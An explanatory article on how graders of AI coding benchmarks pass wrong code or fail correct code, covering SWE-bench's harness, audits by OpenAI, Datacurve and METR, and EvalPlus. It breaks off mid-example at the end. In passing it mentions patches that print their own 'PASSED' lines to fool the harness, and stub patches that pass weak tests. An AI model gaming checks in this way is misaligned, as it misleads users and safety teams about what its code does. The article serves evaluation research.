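# Automated test oracles for generated code: false positives, false negatives and reported success rates

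## How generated code is graded, and how a verdict can be wrong

An AI coding system takes a description of a programming task and returns code. To measure how often the code works, researchers have the system attempt a benchmark of a few hundred or a few thousand tasks. A second program, the grader, tests the code from each attempt and returns pass or fail. The share of attempts that pass is the system's success rate, and leaderboards rank systems by it.

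A grader can pass wrong code (called a *false positive* here), usually because the tests never run the faulty part. It can also fail correct code (a *false negative*), because a test requires a detail that the task never mentioned or because the software supporting the tests failed.

AI companies promote new models with these success rates, and their customers use them to decide what to buy (Ganhotra, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, 2026). SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks, became a standard metric in the releases of leading models, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The scores also inform safety decisions. OpenAI prepared the benchmark partly for its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tracks dangerous capabilities in its models, according to its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).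 At the time, the ability to complete software tasks unaided was a key component of the framework's "Medium" level of risk from autonomous models.

False positives make a tool look better than it is, so a company choosing a tool loses money on them. For a safety team, false negatives are probably worse, since a model that can do more than its score indicates may cross a risk threshold without anyone noticing. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe enough to deploy. Outside the companies, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also follows scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, to ground discussions of AI safety, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

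### Tests and oracles

A test consists of an input and a judgement of whether the resulting output is correct. To test a function that squares numbers, one might call it on 7 and check that it returns 49. Producing inputs is easy, and a computer can generate millions of them overnight. Judging the outputs requires some source of right answers, which software engineers call a *test oracle*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour.

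The difficulty of finding a test oracle, called the *oracle problem*, is old. William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. A few years later Elaine Weyuker wrote about "non-testable" programs, whose correct output nobody can practically work out, such as a program that computes some quantity for the first time. One way around this is to write a second program separately and compare the outputs. If they differ, at least one program is wrong, but matching outputs may both contain the same mistake. Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012, and still judged that researchers had given the problem much less attention than other parts of test automation. Where no automatic oracle is good enough, a person has to judge the output.

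The survey's formal definitions are handy for thinking about graders. Write D(a) when the oracle accepts a behaviour a, and G(a) when a really is correct. G is the *ground truth*, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. Then:

- D is *sound* if D(a) implies G(a), so that everything it accepts is correct.
- D is *complete* if G(a) implies D(a), so that it accepts everything correct.

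Barr and colleagues note that a test oracle cannot in general be both sound (producing no false positives) and complete (producing no false negatives). In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner describes oracles as heuristics that help people make decisions but sometimes lead them to the wrong one.

### One task, from issue to verdict

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for grading work on whole software projects. Its 2,294 tasks come from the public history of 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each task began as an *issue*, in which someone reported a bug or asked for a feature, and a developer answered with a *pull request*, a bundle of code changes that the project merged. The researchers crawled about 93,000 pull requests and kept the 11,407 that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files.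 They then ran those tests before and after each fix, and threw out every task where the installation failed or no test went from failing to passing.

One task comes from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. A user found that the function `kernS`, which turns text into an algebraic expression, crashed on `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The issue is a few lines long and includes code that reproduces the crash. The AI system receives the issue and a snapshot of the whole SymPy repository from before the fix. (An average SWE-bench repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests.) The system does not receive the tests or the developer's fix, which serves as the *reference solution*. It submits its edits as a *patch*, a file that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add.

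The hidden tests come from the developer's pull request. In the SymPy case the developer had added one line, which checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. The test containing that line fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code, so it is a *fail-to-pass* test. Tests that pass both before and after the fix are *pass-to-pass* or regression tests, and they are meant to catch patches that break something else. The median SWE-bench task has 1 fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The grader runs only the test files that the developer's pull request touched, so a patch that breaks a distant part of the project can still pass.

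The *harness*, the software that runs the tests, then starts a container, an isolated environment with the right version of Python and the right libraries. (The 2023 harness used ordinary virtual environments; OpenAI and the benchmark's creators built the container version in 2024.) In the procedure Jimenez and colleagues describe, the harness restores the snapshot, installs the project, adds the hidden tests, applies the submitted patch, runs the test command and saves everything the tests print. If the patch does not apply, for example because its line numbers are off, the harness tries to repair it. A patch that still does not apply scores zero.

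Because the layout of the saved text log varies between projects, a project-specific *log parser* converts it into a list of tests with a status for each, such as passed, failed, skipped or error. Much of the grading policy is set at this step. In the source code that SWE-bench's *Harness API* documents, a required test that is missing from the log normally counts as failed. A skipped test counts as failed if it is a fail-to-pass test but is accepted if it is a regression test. According to a comment in the code, skipped fail-to-pass tests count as failed because a patch that caused all of them to be skipped would otherwise count as fully solving the task. The harness also compares the log with the exit code of the test command (the number by which a finished program signals success or failure), because a patch can print its own "PASSED" lines. For six JavaScript projects, a missing test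 does not count against the patch; only an explicit failure in the log does. The maintainers had to add a check that the tests ran at all, since otherwise a browser that never started would have produced a perfect result.

The harness then computes the fraction of fail-to-pass tests that passed and the fraction of regression tests that still pass, and counts the task as resolved only if both fractions equal 1. The code has a label for partial success, and Jimenez and colleagues analyse several kinds of near miss, such as "Breaking Resolved", for a patch that fixes the issue but damages something else. Neither affects the success rate, so a patch that passes 51 of 52 tests scores zero, the same as an empty patch. Trials that probably failed because of the environment also stay in the total. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* lists them on a separate line, but they remain among the unresolved tasks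 and the errors.

When a patch must pass every required test, adding a test can turn a pass into a fail but never the reverse. Each new test may therefore remove some false positives, but it also brings some risk of new false negatives. To illustrate with a made-up failure rate, suppose that each of 52 required tests has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the patch, and that these failures are independent. A correct patch then fails with probability 1 − 0.999^52, or about 5%. With 121 tests, roughly the average number per task, the probability is about 11%.

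### Smaller and larger tasks

Function-level benchmarks have much simpler graders. HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, gives the system a function's name, its arguments and a short description, and most solutions take a few lines. The grader calls the function on a handful of inputs and compares the results with stored answers. There is no surrounding project to break, so regression tests aren't needed. Programming contests fall in between. The judge runs a complete program on hidden input files, compares what it prints with the expected output, and usually enforces a time limit. If a problem has many valid answers, the organisers have to write a separate program to check them.

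The people who write GitHub issues, unlike those who write contest problems and function descriptions, don't expect a machine to grade the answers. They want a bug fixed, and a developer who already has one particular fix writes the tests later. According to Epoch AI, a research group that runs these benchmarks, a system's changes must satisfy the same tests that validated the developer's solution. Ding (2026) points out in *What the Specification Did Not Say* that passing such tests can require information that the issue description never states, such as the name of a constant or the exact wording of a message.

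Some tasks have hardly any written specification. In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, the system gets a compiled program that it can run but not read, along with the usage documentation, and must write new source code that behaves the same way. The original program is the oracle. An AI agent wrote the tests, and a test went into the suite only if the original program passed it and a dummy program failed it. The grader reports the fraction of tests passed, but Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains that a task counts as resolved only when every test passes.

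### Why a finite set of tests cannot settle correctness

Here is a function that is supposed to report whether a year is a leap year, with three tests:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

assert is_leap(2024) == True
assert is_leap(2023) == False
assert is_leap(2000) == True
```

The function returns True whenever the year is divisible by 4. It passes all three tests but is wrong, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. It returns True for 1900, which was not a leap year. The expected answers in all three tests are correct, but no test uses a century year that isn't divisible by 400.

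A fourth test for 1900 catches this mistake. But a programmer or an AI system could then write `year % 4 == 0 and year != 1900`, which passes all four tests and fails for 2100. A program can pass any finite list of tests by storing the expected answers, looking them up, and returning False for everything else.

There are 2^9999 possible ways to answer yes or no for every year from 1 to 9999, and exactly one of them is right. Three tests fix three of the answers, which leaves 2^9996 ways to pass. A thousand tests leave 2^8999. Testing all 9,999 years would rule out every wrong set of answers, but this is possible only because the list of inputs is short. A function like `kernS` accepts any text, so its inputs can't all be tested. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) makes the general point that the set of programs that pass a given suite is far larger than the set that meets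 the specification, because the suite samples a small part of the possible inputs.

Despite that argument, a pass is still evidence that a program is correct, because nobody picks programs at random from the 2^9996 and most real mistakes produce wrong answers on many inputs. The strength of that evidence depends on which mistakes coding systems make and whether the tests trigger them. Counting possible programs can't establish either, so someone has to inspect the code that passed.

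### The four outcomes

A *trial* is one attempt by one system at one task, ending in one verdict. Code counts as correct here if it does what the task's text asks for and leaves the rest of the project working. Each trial falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the code is correct and whether the verdict is a pass.

| | The grader passes the code | The grader fails the code |
|---|---|---|
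| **The code is correct** | True positive: a patch repairs `kernS` for the reported text and for similar ones. | False negative: a patch makes an ignored option work, but the hidden test looks for a warning that the issue never mentioned. |
| **The code is wrong** | False positive: a patch returns the right answer for the one text in the `kernS` test and still crashes on others. | True negative: a patch leaves `kernS` crashing on the reported text. |

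The false negative in the table is based on a real SWE-bench task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that one function accepted an option called `copy` and then ignored it. A reasonable programmer might make the option work. The scikit-learn developers decided to phase it out instead, and the hidden test checks for a deprecation warning in their exact words, which they had settled on during a discussion that the AI system never sees. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible to solve. (One could object that a patch the maintainers did not want is hardly "correct". But the system had only the issue to go on, and the issue does not say what they wanted.)

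The `kernS` false positive is hypothetical and rather extreme, but it is instructive because OpenAI's reviewers gave this task's tests their best rating and commented that the tests cover all possible solutions. The reviewers had to rate whether the tests reject valid solutions, which these tests don't. They could use a free-form comment to point out that tests accept invalid solutions, but they did not have to rate this.

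The research literature uses "false positive" and "false negative" in different ways. In work on finding bugs, "positive" usually means that a tool raised an alarm, so a false positive is a warning about code that is fine. For a grader, the same error is a false negative. Sometimes the term refers to the tasks rather than the code. When OpenAI writes of a higher "false-positive rate" in building SWE-bench Verified, it means good tasks that the reviewers removed by mistake.

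Filling in the table for real trials also requires knowing whether the code is correct. Barr and colleagues admit that this ground truth is out of reach in all but the most trivial cases. Anyone who audits a grader therefore has to rely on a more careful check instead, such as a larger set of tests or a review by experienced developers, and these can also be wrong.

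## How the error rates of a grader are measured

To measure a grader's error rates, an auditor collects trials, judges the code again by a more careful method, and counts how often the two judgements differ. Medical researchers evaluate a new blood test in much the same way. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, a paper on how to report such studies, explains that researchers compare the test's results with those of a more trusted method, the *reference standard*, and report the test's *sensitivity* and *specificity*. For a grader, sensitivity is the share of correct code that passes, and specificity is the share of wrong code that fails.

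For code, auditors have used expert reviewers, project maintainers, language models and the text of the task as the reference standard, and the choice can determine whether failing a patch counts as a grader error. In the scikit-learn example from the previous section, the grader fails a patch that makes the ignored `copy` option work. Someone who goes by the text of the issue would call the patch correct, but the maintainers would presumably reject it. An expert reviewer or a language model could go either way, depending on how much weight they give to the reference solution.

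### What each reference standard counts as correct

The obvious way to measure a grader's error rate is expert review. For its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, OpenAI ran an automated filter that flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and five experienced software engineers then reviewed each one. They formed a judgement from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before they looked at the filter's analysis. They marked 249 tasks as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. In a parallel review of the same tasks, AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 tasks as broken (27.4%). The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. On 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers picked this problem more often than any other, while the agent review named it for only 4.1%.

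These are all percentages of tasks. An overly strict test still correctly rejects incorrect code, so 34.1% is not the share of verdicts that are wrong.

Experts also disagree with one another about whether a patch is correct. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) had three team members judge 52 patches for five bugs at Google. Every patch had already passed the test from the bug report. Each rater first listed what a valid fix would require. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is what chance would produce, 1 is perfect), was only 0.31. They disagreed about the cause of a bug, whether unnecessary changes were acceptable, and requirements unrelated to function, and they sometimes misunderstood the code. When a rater judged the patches again using a colleague's list, the kappa between that rater's first and second verdicts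 was only 0.35 to 0.49. Three new raters who shared a set of carefully written lists reached 0.66.

An older study of automated bug fixing, *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018), is more reassuring. Researchers who build repair tools often label their own patches as correct or incorrect, and about 89% of those labels matched the labels of independent annotators. (Raw agreement of 89% isn't directly comparable with a kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce.)

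Another option is to judge the patch against the written task. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a patch as wrong if it violates a requirement that the text states, or one that follows from the text and the project's documented behaviour. The evidence must include a test that the reference solution passes and the patch fails. A second AI agent then checks whether the text requires the tested behaviour, because a reference solution also does many things that the task didn't ask for. If the text is ambiguous, an empirical rule lets the researchers attribute the failure to the text and keep the patch's pass.

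Several recent audits report an error only after running code. *Veritas* (2026), which examines the graders of six benchmarks, confirms a defect only after a counterexample has run against the real grader. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applies a similar rule to a set of training tasks. To show that a test is too strict, the auditors must produce an alternative fix that the test rejects. A language model still judges whether that fix is reasonable.

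One input that produces a wrong output is enough to prove a false positive. Tests can't prove that code is correct, so a claimed false negative nearly always depends partly on someone's judgment.

A language model is cheap enough to judge every trial, but its error rates can be high. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) showed three models the patches from 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, covering 250 issues, and asked whether each patch resolved its issue. For the median submission, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the patches that had failed the tests, and Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each accepted about 66%. The three models also rejected between 10% and 22% of the patches that had passed.

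These rates depend heavily on which agent wrote the code. GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69% of a submission's failed patches, depending on the submission, and all three judges tended to accept a larger share of the failed patches from stronger agents. An auditor therefore can't measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them. When Li used error rates from an old version of an agent to correct the judged score of a new version, the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

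Li uses the tests themselves as the reference standard, which is a problem if one wants to check the tests. Some of the failed patches that the judges accepted may be correct patches that an overly strict test rejected. The judges accepted failed patches far more often on issues that few other submissions had solved. Faulty tests would produce that pattern, but so would hard problems that lead to plausible wrong answers.

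Judges do better with more guidance. Shi's team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a list of requirements for each bug, which a language model had drafted and people had corrected (44 of 50 drafts needed changes). On 115 new patches, its agreement with the human consensus was 0.75 where three raters had agreed from the start, and 0.57 overall. Even then, 35% of the patches it called valid were invalid according to the human consensus. Judges can also be inconsistent. *Veritas* reports that the single model judge used in the MCP-Atlas benchmark changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when it received identical input again.

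Maintainers' merge decisions show what happens to code in practice, but maintainers reject working code that would be hard to maintain, and they merge code that doesn't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes in which coding agents had supposedly made a program faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower on the main workload. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from AI agents and found that their odds of needing later fixes were 1.62 times those of human pull requests in the same projects.

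### Four error rates

Once an auditor has chosen a reference standard, every trial falls into one of the four cells from the previous section. TP, FP, TN and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, and N is their total. People use "error rate" for at least four different fractions of these numbers.

| Quantity | Formula | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
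| Wrong code that passes, as a share of all wrong code | FP / (FP + TN) | False positive rate |
| Wrong code that passes, as a share of all passes | FP / (FP + TP) | False discovery rate |
| Wrong code that passes, as a share of all trials | FP / N | None in common use |
| Correct code that fails, as a share of all correct code | FN / (FN + TP) | False negative rate |

The false positive rate is 1 minus the specificity, and the false negative rate is 1 minus the sensitivity.

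The three fractions for false positives can differ widely. For example, a grader might pass all correct code and 20% of wrong code. If a strong system gets 80 of 100 attempts right, 4 of its 20 wrong patches pass, so about 5% of its 84 passes are wrong. If a weak system gets 20 of 100 right, 16 of its 80 wrong patches pass, so 44% of its 36 passes are wrong. The tests and the false positive rate are the same for both systems, but anyone who compared only the shares of bad passes would conclude that the grader used on the weak system was about nine times worse.

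The false discovery rate is the relevant measure for a user deciding whether to trust a particular pass. The false positive rate describes the tests better, although it also varies between systems, because they make different mistakes and some mistakes are easier to catch. The score depends directly on false positives as a share of all trials.

### Auditing only passes or only failures

The true share of correct code follows from the reported success rate:

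true share = success rate − FP/N + FN/N

An auditor who rechecks only the passes can find false positives but not false negatives, so the corrected score can only fall or stay the same. If the auditor rechecks only the failures, the score can only rise or stay the same. The size of the change is evidence about the grader, but the direction is not, because it depends on which results the auditor chose to recheck.

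TestJack audits only the trials that passed their tests. Yao and colleagues collected 8,862 trials from recent models on five benchmarks and found that 1,545 of the 4,487 passes violated the written task. Counting these as failures lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. The 4,375 trials that failed the tests were used only in the denominator. If 35% of them were correct code that the tests wrongly rejected, the two kinds of error would cancel and the original 50.6% would be right.

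To audit SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious problems with the tests or the description in 59.4% of these tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. The 59.4% rate can't be extended to the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, where weak tests would be most likely to go unnoticed.

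The SWE-Bench Pro audit has a milder version of the same limitation because the engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks the filter had flagged. Any broken tasks among the other 445 stayed in the benchmark and were treated as sound.

In medicine this is called *partial verification bias*. If the reference standard is an invasive procedure, doctors are more likely to perform it on patients whose first test was positive. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of statistical methods, explains that leaving out the unverified patients makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. Auditing only passes is the extreme case. All the code the auditor has checked, correct or wrong, has passed, so sensitivity appears to be 100% and specificity zero.

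An audit that checks only accepted programs or only rejected ones can still bound the true share of correct code. If the reference standard is right, subtracting the false positives from the reported pass rate gives a lower bound, and adding the false negatives gives an upper bound. Estimating the share itself requires checking a sample of both accepted and rejected programs.

### Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE

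Datacurve, a startup, did check both. In May 2026 it released a benchmark, DeepSWE, and an audit comparing DeepSWE's graders with those of SWE-Bench Pro. DeepSWE has 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects and five programming languages. According to Epoch AI, its makers wrote the tasks from scratch and the tests by hand, to check what the program does rather than how it is implemented.

Datacurve audited the graders of SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE. It drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had about ten agent configurations attempt every task three times, for roughly 900 trials per benchmark. A language-model judge then assessed whether each patch solved the problem. Datacurve reported 8.5% false positives and 24.0% false negatives for SWE-Bench Pro, and 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE.

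Datacurve's error rates for the graders of SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE appear to be percentages of all trials. VentureBeat, a technology news site, wrote that SWE-Bench Pro's graders "rejected correct implementations 24% of the time", which most readers would take to mean 24% of all correct code. But Datacurve also reported that the judge and the grader disagreed in 32% of all SWE-Bench Pro trials. If 8.5% of wrong code passed and 24% of correct code failed, the overall disagreement would be a weighted average of the two rates and could not exceed 24%. Adding the rates gives 32.5%, which matches the reported figure apart from rounding. For DeepSWE, the error rates of 0.3% and 1.1% add up to exactly the 1.4% disagreement reported.

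This makes a considerable difference. Suppose that half of the SWE-Bench Pro trials passed (an assumption, to keep the numbers simple). Out of 1,000 trials, the audit's figures then give:

| | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 415 | 240 | 655 |
| Wrong code | 85 | 260 | 345 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The grader passed 500 of the 1,000 trials, for a reported success rate of 50%, but 655 trials (65.5%) produced correct code. The grader rejected 240 of those 655 correct patches, or 37%. The headline figure of 24% is lower because it is a share of all 1,000 trials. The grader also passed 85 wrong patches, which were 25% of the 345 wrong patches and 17% of the 500 passes. Auditing only the passes would have lowered the score to 41.5%, and auditing only the failures would have raised it to 74%.

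The conditional figures change with the assumed pass rate. At 40%, for example, the grader would be rejecting 43% of correct code.

These numbers are less precise than they would be with 900 independent trials, because the trials come from only 30 tasks and all 30 attempts at a task face the same tests. If a test requires a function name that the task never mentioned, it will probably reject most of the valid attempts. The 24% corresponds to about 216 trials, and as few as eight badly written tasks could account for all of them. If the 900 trials were independent, the margin of error on 24% would be about 3 points either way. If verdict errors on the same task have a correlation of 0.5 (a guess), the sample is equivalent to only about 58 independent trials, and the margin grows to 11 points.

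VentureBeat notes that a language model, not a human reviewer, assigned the verdicts in Datacurve's analysis. Li's judges saw only the issue and the patch, so their error rates may not apply to Datacurve's judge, but they show that a judge's accuracy has to be measured. If the judge is too lenient, it will count true negatives as false negatives, the most common error the audit found.

Datacurve also had an interest in the result, since it was comparing its own product with a competitor's. It published its tasks and the full records of the agents' attempts, so others can check its work. Yao and colleagues used the written task as their standard and refuted DeepSWE passes in 20% of all the trials they considered, compared with Datacurve's figure of 0.3%.

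There could well be a large difference between the two benchmarks despite all this, because eight clusters of bad verdicts in one sample and almost none in the other would be very unlikely if the graders were equally good. The exact error rates are much less certain.

### METR's study of maintainers

In March 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published a study that used maintainers' judgments as the reference standard for SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus and GPT-5.

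METR uploaded each change to a private copy of the project on GitHub, where the maintainers reviewed it much as they would any other, with two exceptions. The projects' automatic checks did not run on these old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed a grader built from tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a given change, although they could sometimes have guessed. METR looked for signs that they grew harsher as they saw the same issue repeatedly, and found none.

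The most useful part of the design is the human baseline. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written changes, mixed in with the AI's work. They accepted only 68% of these, although the projects had merged every one years earlier. Treating the raw merge decisions as the truth would therefore mean counting about a third of the benchmark's reference solutions as wrong.

METR adjusted for noise in the maintainers' decisions by dividing every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. After the adjustment, the grader's success rates were still 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' on average (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for this noise.

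The baseline comes from only 47 changes, so a simple calculation puts its 95% range at roughly 55% to 81%. METR's standard errors don't include this uncertainty. The gap between the grader's scores and the maintainers' varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. METR found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's, but considers this weak evidence because the result depends on which models it includes.

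Only part of the gap consists of false positives. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes did not fix the issue, had bugs or broke other code, and these are false positives because the tests missed functional errors. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Passing these was not a grading error, because the tests are only meant to establish whether the code works. The mix of failures differed between models. The acceptance rate barely changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, but many attempts went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than Anthropic's models.

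The figure of 24.2 points probably overstates the functional errors, but fussiness doesn't seem to explain all of the rest. METR also asked how close each change was to being mergeable, and counted anything above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human-written changes succeeded by this measure, but the AI's scores were still around half of what the grader reported.

METR also made a small check for false negatives. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that the grader had failed, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue (3.7%). The main analysis therefore assumes that there were no false negatives. However, the patches were not a random sample, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate from near zero to about 19%. The result is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding of flawed tests in 82 often-failed tasks. The difference may be partly because OpenAI deliberately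 picked tasks that a good model kept failing, and partly because maintainers apply a stricter standard and reject some patches that OpenAI's engineers would call functionally correct.

METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because the agents had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would read the reviewer's comments and try again.

### Turning review comments into tests

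Merge decisions reflect both important requirements and personal taste, and they vary between maintainers. In *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to keep only the requirements that can be tested. They collect comments requesting changes from real code reviews and discard those about formatting, naming and documentation. The remaining comments set constraints such as keeping an interface compatible with older code. In one review of Pydantic, a data-validation library, a contributor had added the feature people wanted in a way that would have broken a public interface, so the reviewer asked for an optional parameter instead.

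The researchers then move each constraint to a suitable place in another project. An AI agent plants a bug there and writes a functional test for the bug and a separate test for the constraint. It also writes two repairs. The first passes both tests, which shows that a system can satisfy them together. The second passes the functional test but fails the constraint test, which shows that the constraint rules out a repair the functional test would accept. After automatic checks and a manual inspection, 303 tasks in 75 Python projects remained.

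Four models attempted every task with the constraint visible to them. They produced 644 patches that passed the functional tests, and 221 of these (34.3%) failed the constraint test. GPT-5.5 repaired 74.9% of the bugs when judged by the functional tests alone, and 52.8% when its patches also had to pass the constraint test. Like any audit of passes, this one could not have raised the repair rate.

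Some of these violations are functional errors by any standard. The constraints that models broke most often included those requiring a fix to cover related cases as well as the reported one. A patch that breaks such a constraint resembles the hypothetical `kernS` patch, which handles one expression and crashes on others. GPT-5.5 broke 37% of these constraints in patches that had passed the functional test. Other constraints are closer to a maintainer's preference. In one task, the issue requires an explicit error when a data type is unsupported, and the constraint also requires the error message to name the type.

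He et al. also ran the models without showing them the constraints. Their rates imply that, in this setting, about 49% of the patches that passed the functional tests failed the constraint test. Not all of these are false positives. A system that has read only the issue cannot know that the message must name the type, and a grader that failed its patch for this would produce a false negative, because the code does everything the task asked for.

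## Incomplete tests: how wrong code passes

To catch a bug, a test has to run the faulty code, use an input for which the bug changes the result, and check the part of the result that changed. If no test in the suite does all three, the wrong code passes.

### Untested inputs and branches

One HumanEval task is to write a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's function found the right elements but turned the sorted list into a set in its last line, and Python sets do not keep their elements in order. HumanEval's tests for this task include cases where the answer is `[2, 3]` or `[2, 3, 4]`, and the function passed. When both lists are `[6, 8, 1]`, it returns the right numbers in the wrong order.

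The wrong code passed the tests because of how Python stores sets. The standard version of Python keeps a small set in a table with eight slots, places each small whole number by its remainder after division by 8, and reads the slots in order. So 2, 3 and 4 go into slots 2, 3 and 4 and come out sorted, but 8 goes into slot 0 and comes out before 1 and 6. Adding more tests can't reveal the bug if their answers contain only numbers from 0 to 7.

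*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reports finding this bug with EvalPlus, a tool that adds tests to existing benchmarks. For each of HumanEval's 164 tasks, ChatGPT read the reference solution and proposed about 30 inputs. EvalPlus then altered these repeatedly, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce about 1,000 more. It ran the reference solution on every input to get the expected output. A function that expects a positive number may do anything when it receives a negative one, so the researchers also wrote conditions for valid inputs for 83 tasks and discarded inputs that broke them. The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764.1.

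With the extra tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Each model had one attempt per task in this comparison, so the drops mean that 20 of GPT-4's 145 passing solutions and 16 of ChatGPT's 120 were wrong.

Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of the reference solutions, or 11%. One date-validation function rejected 31 December because its author had left out a pair of brackets, so Python applied the 30-day limit to every month. None of the original tests exposed this error. New tests with expected outputs from this function would have failed correct code, so the researchers rewrote and tested all the reference solutions.

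Other bugs are in code that no test runs. If a function handles empty lists in a separate branch and every test uses a non-empty list, the tests can pass even if that branch is wrong. Software engineers look for such gaps by measuring *coverage*, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run.

Full coverage still leaves many bugs undetected. The leap-year function in the first section, for example, has only one line of logic, and every test runs it. For each task, EvalPlus selected a small subset of the tests, about 11 on average, that covers the same branches as the full set. GPT-4 scored 86.0% on these subsets, which means they caught only 4 of its 20 wrong solutions. Another subset of about 11 tests, chosen to detect small bugs planted in the reference solutions, caught 9. A subset of about 14 tests, chosen to catch wrong solutions from other models, caught 16.

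The choice of tests seems to matter more than their number, because random inputs rarely trigger some bugs. If a bug affects a fraction p of random inputs, the probability that n independent random tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n. For a bug that affects 1% of inputs, this probability is 37% with 100 tests and about 0.05% with 764. For a bug that affects one input in 100,000, it is still 99% with 764 tests. Random tests therefore catch common bugs quickly, but adding more of them catches few of the rare ones.

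In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested wrong programs that people had submitted to contest problems. A hundred random tests per problem caught about 83% of these programs, and by then additional tests were catching very few more. Fifty tests caught about 94% when a language model designed them after studying people's correct and incorrect solutions.

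### Assertions that check too little

A test can run the faulty code on a revealing input and still not check the part of the answer that is wrong. Here is a made-up test for the HumanEval task about common elements:

```python
result = common([6, 8, 1], [6, 8, 1])
assert isinstance(result, list)
assert len(result) == 3
```

The test checks only the type and length of the answer, so it accepts any list of three items, including ChatGPT's unsorted answer and `[0, 0, 0]`. Programmers sometimes write assertions like these when the exact output is long or varies from run to run.

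When a contest problem has many valid answers, the program that checks them has to confirm that an answer meets every condition in the problem. A loose checker confirms only some of the conditions, so it can accept wrong answers. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested checkers with wrong outputs in the right format, or outputs that met only some of the constraints, and repaired the checkers that accepted them.

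Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro includes a more extreme case, from a task based on vuls, an open-source vulnerability scanner. A patch passed although it contained only a *stub*, a placeholder that does none of the real code's work. The tests checked the constants around the stub but not what the missing code was supposed to do.

A benchmark can require at least one test to fail before the fix, as SWE-bench does, and still accept a stub. For example, a test that refers to an undefined constant fails on the old code but passes once someone defines the constant, even if the rest of the feature is missing.

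Tests that already pass before the fix can't show whether the fix works. The median SWE-bench task has only one fail-to-pass test, so a suite of 52 tests may contain just one check of what the user asked for.

### Tests written for one developer's fix

Developers usually write the tests in a pull request to confirm that their own fix works and to catch later changes that break it. They know how the fix works, and their reviewers can read the code, so the tests don't need to rule out mistakes the developer didn't make. But a benchmark uses the same tests to judge code from systems that may make different mistakes.

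Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, give an example from Django, a Python web framework. The issue asked for a change in how Django starts the command-line client for PostgreSQL, a database. Django should call Python's `subprocess.run` and pass the password in an environment variable named `PGPASSWORD`. Environment variables have to be text, so the developer's fix converts the password to text first. Many AI systems left out the conversion:

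```python
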